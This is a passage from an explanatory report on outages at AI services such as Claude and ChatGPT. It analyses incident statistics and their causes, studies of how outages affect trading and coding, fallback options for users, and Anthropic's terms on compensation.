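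The comparison with the mean makes the outage look more ordinary than it was, because Wu's selection leaves out incidents shorter than an hour. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) includes these shorter incidents. It covers 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by August 2024. Half of the incidents affecting the Claude chatbot were over within 56 minutes, against 79 minutes for ChatGPT, and about 83% of Anthropic's incidents ended within three hours. Measured the same way, from the first notice to the "resolved" notice, the database outage of 11 March lasted 2 hours 44 minutes, so it was longer than roughly four in five of Anthropic's earlier incidents.

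Chu and colleagues found more failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on weekdays than at weekends, with a peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. The timing of the March outage was typical, as it began on a weekday shortly before those hours.

The 11 March outage was unusual because the API kept working. In the older data, Anthropic's API had an outage on 24 of the 29 days when its chatbot had one (83%), while OpenAI's API had one on 31 of ChatGPT's 63 outage days (49%). Outages on the same day did not necessarily have the same cause.

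The same researchers report that 71.79% of Anthropic's incidents hit all three of its services (chatbot, API and Console), while only 8.20% of OpenAI's hit all four of the services they tracked. Both percentages are probably too high. The researchers' chart shows 168 Anthropic incidents that hit all three services, but their dataset contains only 141 Anthropic reports. They seem to have counted each incident once for every service it affected. Counting each incident only once gives 56 of 104 incidents for Anthropic, or 54%, and 9 of 335 for OpenAI, or just under 3%. The share is still far higher for Anthropic. Some of the difference may come from how employees fill in the form, since a cautious employee might mark every product as affected.

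### Why the counts cannot rank companies

In AIDA, Anthropic had far more developer disruptions than OpenAI, but OpenAI's lasted longer in total. Which company appears more reliable therefore depends on whether one counts incidents or hours, and it can also depend on the type of average. In Chu and colleagues' data, ChatGPT had a longer median gap between incidents than Claude (2.04 days against 1.74) but a shorter mean gap (4.01 days against 4.79).

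A bigger problem is that companies decide which incidents to publish. AIDA lists 579 incidents for Moonshot and four for Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot probably posts nearly every incident and Alibaba almost none, since Moonshot's Kimi is unlikely to have failed 145 times as often as Qwen. IsDown's *Hugging Face vs OpenAI* also warns that a service may report more incidents because it is more transparent.

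Companies also differ in how they divide failures into incidents. On 12 March 2026, Anthropic opened a new incident, *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), for what it described as a repeat of an issue from earlier that day. Pingoru (2026) recorded another incident, for errors on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic opened at 21:56 UTC on 26 March and closed after 2 hours 53 minutes. The long failure of the same two models began about six hours later under a separate entry. Anthropic's postmortem, which Pingoru also copied, refers to "March 26–27" and may cover both entries. If so, one network fault produced two incidents, and the time difference with California doesn't fully explain the two dates.

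Alert sites also add duplicates. IsDown logged the database outage twice, once under Anthropic and once under Claude, and labelled both "minor". Wu's merging should combine those two entries. It is less likely to combine two official entries that are hours apart, and perhaps it shouldn't, since users had a working service in between.

Durations also depend on how long a company keeps an incident open while engineers watch the repair. In the older data, this last stage took up 68% of the resolution time for ChatGPT and 55% for Claude. Part of OpenAI's longer average in AIDA could therefore come from its caution about declaring a problem solved.

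User complaints don't depend on companies disclosing their failures. Downdetector's owner, Ookla, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports in the United States. Four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 in a 90-day quarter, which fits the run of failures in March. But this measure exaggerates the trouble at a fast-growing service. If Ookla took the median from the whole period it studied, January 2025 to mid-April 2026, a service that gained most of its users near the end would get more complaints on any late day, so a smaller fault would push it over the threshold.

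AIDA is more useful for estimating how long a typical disruption lasts, or for tracking one company over time if its reporting habits stay the same, than for ranking companies. A fair ranking would require months of identical signed-in tests of each service.

### Causes in public and internal records

Two studies drew on Microsoft's internal incident system, where engineers record what broke and how they repaired it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, began with hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. To study the causes, they used a smaller set of severe incidents that each had a detailed diagnosis. Microsoft's policy kept them from publishing how many incidents this set contained. Two researchers labelled the causes independently, and their labels agreed almost perfectly.

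*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Five engineers sorted the incidents into four categories. A second round of labelling on 31 of the incidents matched the first about 90% of the time.

| Record | Causes, as a share of the incidents classified |
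|---|---|
| Wu: public reports that state a cause | Upstream cloud provider 27%, deployment or configuration change 20%, overload 19%, software bug 15%, network routing 14% |
| Chen and colleagues: severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bug 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1%, operator error 12.7% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues: severe inference incidents | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |

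The first row has the weakest evidence. Wu found that companies name no cause in 95% of their status reports. If that also holds for the 709 developer disruptions, the percentages describe about 35 incidents, and the top two causes differ by two or three incidents. Companies may also be more willing to publish a cause when a supplier is at fault, which would inflate the share for upstream clouds.

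Only about 6% of the earlier reports that Chu and colleagues collected came with a postmortem (29 of OpenAI's 365 and two of Anthropic's 141). By that standard, Anthropic's two sentences about its database were more than customers usually got.

Changes to settings are a leading cause of failure in both the public reports (20%) and the first Microsoft study (24.5%), followed closely by software bugs. Overload also has a similar share in internal and public records. Resource exhaustion made up 29% of the 94 inference-engine failures, or about 17% of all 156 incidents, close to the 19% in AIDA.

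The first two rows both start with 27% by coincidence. Wu's figure covers failures at an outside cloud company. Microsoft is the cloud company, so its figure covers its own hardware, networks and storage. Most of Microsoft's figure (17.8 of the 27.2 points) is what Chen and colleagues call "infrastructure maintenance issues". They describe these as failing hardware, such as worn-out GPUs, so the category doesn't count outages that began with maintenance work.

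Internal records also include problems that would rarely appear on a status page. In 14.5% of the severe incidents in the first study, the service responded normally but the answer was poor or a content filter misfired. Another 35.7% were failed deployments, such as a customer's customised model not becoming available on time. Only the remaining half, which the researchers call degraded performance, resembles an outage in the ordinary sense.

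The 60% for inference engines differs sharply from the other two rows partly because of how incidents were labelled. The largest group within it is timeouts, at about 40%, and a timeout is a symptom that can have many causes. When an incident had several contributing factors, the engineers labelled it by whichever appeared first in the written summary. According to *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, an engine that runs out of resources because of faulty machines counts as an infrastructure failure, while an overloaded engine on healthy machines counts as an engine failure. Chen and colleagues had no engine category, so they would have had to file many of the same incidents under infrastructure, configuration or code.

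### How long recovery takes

The follow-up gives recovery times for the 156 inference incidents, from the start of the fault until engineers had contained it. The median was eight hours in April 2025, seven in May and six in June. A quarter of the incidents took longer than 32, 49 and 12 hours in those months. (The paper's abstract describes 49 hours as the upper limit, but its chart gives that as the 75th percentile, so some incidents in May lasted longer still.)

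These times are several times longer than the medians of about an hour in the public records, for reasons that have little to do with the engineers' skill. About 96% of the inference incidents affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses at which the platform offers a model. Most customers would therefore have noticed nothing, so engineers were under less pressure to hurry and could leave some incidents until business hours. The times also count from the start of the fault, whereas those in public records often count from the first notice. Microsoft's severity scale runs from 0, the most severe, to 4, and all 156 incidents were rated 2 or 2.5. A failure as large as that of 11 March might have been rated more severe and drawn a faster response.

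Chen and colleagues compared AI services with the rest of Microsoft's cloud. Incidents in AI services took 72% longer to contain on average, at 1.12 units of time against 0.65 for the others. Microsoft did not disclose the unit. Late detection is one likely reason for the difference. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others, and almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

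Detection may have improved since the earlier study. Monitors caught 74% of the severe inference incidents in 2025, compared with about 62% of the AI incidents in that study, although the two samples differ in severity and in the services they cover. Repair still depended heavily on people. Engineers manually made an urgent change to code or settings in 28% of the inference incidents and manually added capacity in about 10%. In 48%, they only watched and confirmed that the fault had passed.

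Engineers also tend to restore service before they correct the underlying mistake. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents in the first study, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They resolved twice as many by undoing a recent change.

### Whether this applies to an account database

Storage caused 4.7% of the severe incidents in the first Microsoft study. In the second, it accounted for about 4% of the 31 infrastructure failures, which is a single incident out of 156. Neither figure is good evidence that failures like the one on 11 March are rare. The second study, by Ranganathan and colleagues, covered the path from the API gateway through a load balancer to the model. A database of accounts and sessions lies outside that path, so its failures would hardly appear in the data however often they happened. The first study is broader, and its storage category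 includes delays in reading and writing data, but it does not separate account databases from the storage that holds models and training files.

Repairs that work for model servers are also poorly suited to account databases. Many model servers hold identical copies of a model, so engineers can restart one or send its traffic elsewhere with little disruption. An account database changes with every sign-in, so a replacement must have all the latest changes before it can take over.

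Engineers at the inference platform kept connections alive during long requests, and for one customer the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. This remedy helps when the model is working normally and needs more time, but with a slow database it could have done harm, because longer waits would tie up more of the connection pool.

The findings on configuration changes and on undoing them are more relevant because they concern how companies run software in general. They still match Anthropic's failure only loosely, since engineers can often restore an old setting in minutes but may have no quick way to reverse a half-finished database operation. The postmortems from Clerk and OpenAI are closer evidence for this kind of failure than either Microsoft study, but a handful of cases cannot show how often account databases fail.

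## What outages show about dependence on AI

No one appears to have measured how badly the outage of 11 March affected Claude's users. The available accounts are anecdotes, mostly from programmers who posted on Hacker News during it. One, who was unwell and had a deadline, found Claude painfully slow. Another joked about drinking tea and collecting a salary whenever Claude was down. One suggested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as a backup, and another asked how to run a model on an Apple computer. A subscriber who had lost access about an hour earlier asked whether Anthropic would extend their plan, which expired that day. People who were unaffected had little reason to join the discussion, so the thread is a poor guide to the typical user's experience.

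### What developers did when Claude failed

Journalists have interviewed developers about Claude outages, though apparently not about this one. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* summarizes an article that it attributes to Business Insider, with the line "I guess I'll write code like a caveman" in its headline. The article covers outages on a Monday and a Tuesday, probably 2 and 3 March.

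The joke is older than that article. Slashdot's report on an earlier Claude outage, apparently in September 2025, quoted a user who remembered the joke from a previous failure. Developers also looked for other tools or considered coding by hand during the outage Slashdot covered, according to *AI Outage Reveals Developers Vulnerability Without Coding Assistants*, This Week Health's summary of an Ars Technica report.

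A Meta software engineer in the Business Insider article switched to tasks other than coding, thinking that writing code by hand might be slower. The engineer doubted they had lost the ability to code, but found it easier to use a language model even for the simplest things. This is a milder form of dependence than the headline suggests.

Switching tasks also makes the cost of an outage hard to calculate. Suppose a task takes one hour with Claude and four by hand, and Claude is down for three hours. A programmer with three hours of other useful work loses almost no working time. A programmer with no other work can code by hand, completing three-quarters of the task during the outage and the rest in 15 minutes once Claude returns, and finishes 2 hours 15 minutes late. Multiplying the number of users by the length of the outage and an hourly wage would count three lost hours for each of them.

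### Why researchers study outages

An AI outage is what researchers call a natural experiment, because it takes the tool away from all its users at a time they did not choose. If trading or coding falls when a chatbot fails and recovers when service returns, reliance on the chatbot is a likely explanation. Comparing heavy AI users with other people reveals little about what AI does, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

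This reasoning assumes that nothing else changed the activity at the same moment, which may be false if heavy use caused the outage. One user in Slashdot's report complained that AI services started failing whenever American working hours began. Comparing outages with the same time of day on other dates accounts for that daily pattern, but not for a sudden surge. If big financial news sends investors to ChatGPT and overloads it, trading would have been unusually high that hour anyway, so the outage would seem to reduce trading less than it did. A cloud failure that disables both ChatGPT and trading apps would make ChatGPT's effect on trading look larger than it was.

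Outage studies also underestimate dependence on AI when users switch to another chatbot or when the studies rely on late status notices. A study that dated the 11 March outage from Anthropic's first notice would count the first 27 minutes of the outage as normal service.

A legal ban avoids the problem of overload, because the service does not fail. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study what open-source developers did when they lost access and when they regained it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a study of the same ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found that less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. Losing a tool therefore doesn't always reduce output. However, coding tools were much weaker in 2023, and a month's ban gives people more time to adapt than a three-hour outage.

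Counts of trades or code also leave out frustration and improvised workarounds, which diaries can record. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) uses diaries to study how knowledge workers experience going without language models.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article on research at Singapore Management University. The figure comes from *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), which also found a larger drop for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, and for companies whose institutional shareholders trade often. Coincidence is a less likely explanation because a tool that reads documents quickly should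 matter most in those cases.

The result is early and based on eight events from a time when ChatGPT had few strong competitors. Cheng told Lee that large institutions now typically use several AI tools, and that this makes the fear of one outage shutting down the market unwarranted.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), a later study of small investors, found an effect of similar size. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3% during 21 full ChatGPT outages in American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, the study compared every five-minute interval in an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. The final sample had about 1.56 million intervals from 2,340 stocks.

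Given the reported margin of error, the true fall in volume could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The drop persisted when He excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, so a surge of news is a less likely explanation. But the two studies cover some of the same months and may share outages, so He's result is not fully independent support for the first study.

Researchers disagree about whether the trades lost during outages were useful. Cheng and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helps share prices reflect information about companies over the long run. Another researcher, He, found that prices were about 9% less volatile during outages, and argues that ChatGPT pushes small investors towards the same trades and the same overreactions. A fall in activity during an outage can show that people rely on a tool, but not that the tool benefits them or anyone else.

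### Writing code and running it

Wu compared the registry of AI outages with automated trading on blockchains. These public ledgers record both the release of a new trading program and the trades it later makes, so the comparison can show whether an outage stopped the same operators from writing software, running it, or both.

The main analysis covers 8,997 operators over 650 days. These operators are blockchain addresses, not confirmed individuals or firms. The analysis estimates how many released a new trading program around an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, compared with the usual number for that month and day of the week.

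| Day | Operators releasing new programs (normal = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

According to Wu, programs that were nearly ready missed their release on the day of the outage, and the second dip came two days later, when programs that had still needed writing missed theirs. The rise on the third day could be delayed work arriving, although its interval is also consistent with no change. The four-day total was about 15% below normal, with an interval from almost no loss to a 31% loss.

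Trading programs already in use kept running. Across outages at all the AI companies in the registry, arbitrage, a common type of automated trade, ran at 99% of its normal rate. Arbitrage programs have to decide within milliseconds, so they cannot wait several seconds for a language model to respond before each trade.

Several checks support the idea that AI outages delayed the new code. Adjusting for simultaneous cloud failures barely changed the result, and the same operators released non-trading programs at close to the normal rate. AI can write those programs too, so it is unclear why the outages affected them so little, though many may be routine copies that need little new code.

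Other results are weaker. On a second blockchain, Base, the number of operators releasing trading programs fell only to 0.88, two days after a disruption, and the hourly count of new programs did not change across all companies' outages. On the main blockchain, Ethereum, forced sales of borrowers' collateral were well below normal during outages, but the drop did not consistently start and end with them, and Wu does not explain it. The ledger does not record which AI tools an operator uses. The evidence for a delay in new code is fairly good, but the one-third figure should not be applied to programmers in general.

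Customer support appears to be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. Wu takes this to mean that they had learned routines from the assistant.

These findings are consistent if the effect of an outage depends on whether the work still needs new answers from the AI. A support worker can remember a good reply to a common complaint, but a programmer needs new code and an investor has to read each new earnings report. A finished trading program already contains any code an AI helped write, while business software that asks a model to answer every customer would stop immediately if the API failed. The outage of 11 March did not test that kind of dependence, since API traffic continued.

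### Why the studies can't price the March outage

Wu's model can be scaled down to an outage of 2 hours 54 minutes, or 2.9 hours, because it assumes that every additional hour has the same proportional effect:

0.67^(2.9 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.87

That would mean about 13% fewer operators releasing new trading programs that day, with an interval of roughly 3% to 23%. This is only an illustration, because Wu's estimate averages over many kinds of disruption, and on 11 March programmers with valid tokens or API keys could keep working. Blockchain traders are also an unusual group, and the model doesn't estimate the loss from releasing a program two days late.

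Estimating the cost to all Claude users would require knowing how many lost access, how long each was without it, how much work they caught up on later, and what the work they never caught up on was worth. Anthropic has not published the first two figures, and they cannot be worked out from Downdetector's reports. The trading studies do not help because they concern a different chatbot in earlier years, and a trade that does not happen is not necessarily a loss.

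### Which fallbacks would have worked

Most of the alternatives below would probably have helped on 11 March, but only for people who had set them up in advance.

| Fallback | Would it have worked on 11 March? | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An API key in Claude Code | Yes, if created earlier | API charges on top of the subscription |
| A year-long Claude Code token | Probably, if created earlier | No extra fee, but a stolen token may work for months |
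| Claude through Amazon or Google | Probably | Usage charges and a separate account |
| Another company's AI | Yes, unless it also failed | A second subscription or bill, and different results |
| A model on the user's own computer | Yes | A powerful computer, and usually weaker results |

For programmers who already had an API key, using it was the most direct remedy. In May, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens through the API, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). At those prices, a hypothetical afternoon's work using two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $7.50, before any discount for repeated text. Anthropic warns that having both a subscription login and a key active can lead to unexpected charges.

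Since 7 October, Max, Ultra and Team plans have included monthly API credits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). Pro, the cheapest paid plan, is not listed. The credits cover the API and Claude Code's non-interactive mode when it runs with a key from a linked Console account. Anthropic's *How can I advance my Claude API usage to tier 2* puts the Team credit at $500 a month.

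Some API requests also failed on 29 September, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), so an API key would have been less dependable that day.

The year-long token avoids API charges and should have kept working as long as Anthropic's servers could check it without the slow database. No published account confirms that anyone used one successfully during the outage.

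Customers who use Claude through a cloud company avoid Anthropic's own sign-in. Amazon hosts and manages Claude on Bedrock, and Google on Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Customers pay the cloud company at Anthropic's rates unless they have agreed otherwise. Anthropic now also offers teams a gateway that they run themselves. It signs developers in through their employer's identity system and sends model requests to a cloud company.

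Amazon also sells reserved capacity for Claude. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) lists a target of 99.5% uptime for model responses and commitments of one or three months. The tier first covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) announced its extension to two more models in January. In a 31-day month, 99.5% uptime allows 223 minutes of downtime, longer than the whole 11 March outage, so a separate sign-in was more useful than the uptime target for avoiding that failure.

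Using a second AI company as a backup protects against more kinds of failure. One Hacker News commenter who runs a software business keeps two providers configured, so that requests can move to the second when errors rise on the first, and found the added complexity worthwhile. On 11 March, businesses that used only the Claude API did not need to switch.

The replacement may also work differently. Another commenter had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a fix of one or two lines, and it added about 200 lines and began restructuring the program. The commenter stopped it and went back to Claude. A programmer who tries the backup for the first time during an outage may lose time learning how it behaves.

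Local models keep working even if every AI company's service is down. Programs such as LM Studio and Ollama run them on the user's own computer, with no charge per request. Models small enough for an ordinary laptop are much less capable than Claude, so they suit small edits better than long independent tasks.

People who used only the chatbot had fewer options, because an API key or a year-long token does not give access to Claude.ai. They could have used another company's chatbot or put an API key into a separate chat program, but neither would have given them their stored conversations. They could also have kept copies of important documents outside Claude for free.

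### What Anthropic owes its customers

Anthropic's standard terms do not promise compensation for outages. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for customers outside Europe took effect in October 2025 and covered individual subscribers on 11 March. Under these terms, Anthropic offers the service "as available" and does not refund payments, except where the terms or the law provide otherwise. It also excludes liability for nearly all damages as far as the law permits, and caps any remaining liability at $100 or the previous six months' payments, whichever is greater.

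Neither the postmortem nor the notices for 11 March mentioned refunds or extensions, but customers can still ask for a refund. Apple decides on requests for plans bought through its App Store, and Anthropic's support team checks the eligibility of customers who subscribed on Android, according to Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*.

The outage took up 0.39% of the month, so a proportional refund would have been 8 cents on a $20 subscription or 78 cents on a $200 one. Counting only working hours would raise those amounts to about 35 cents and $3.50. A subscriber's actual loss could have been far more if the outage made them miss a deadline, or less if they just took a break.

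Businesses get no uptime guarantee under the standard contract either. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans, provide no credits for downtime. They exclude damages for lost profits and the cost of substitute services, and limit other damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's published list of legal documents for customers does not include a service level agreement, the usual contract for promising a level of uptime.

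Ordinary API requests receive "best-effort availability", according to Anthropic's *Service tiers*. Anthropic used to sell a Priority Tier that targeted 99.5% uptime, but now offers it only to customers with existing commitments, and not for its newest models. Large customers may have negotiated stronger promises in private contracts.
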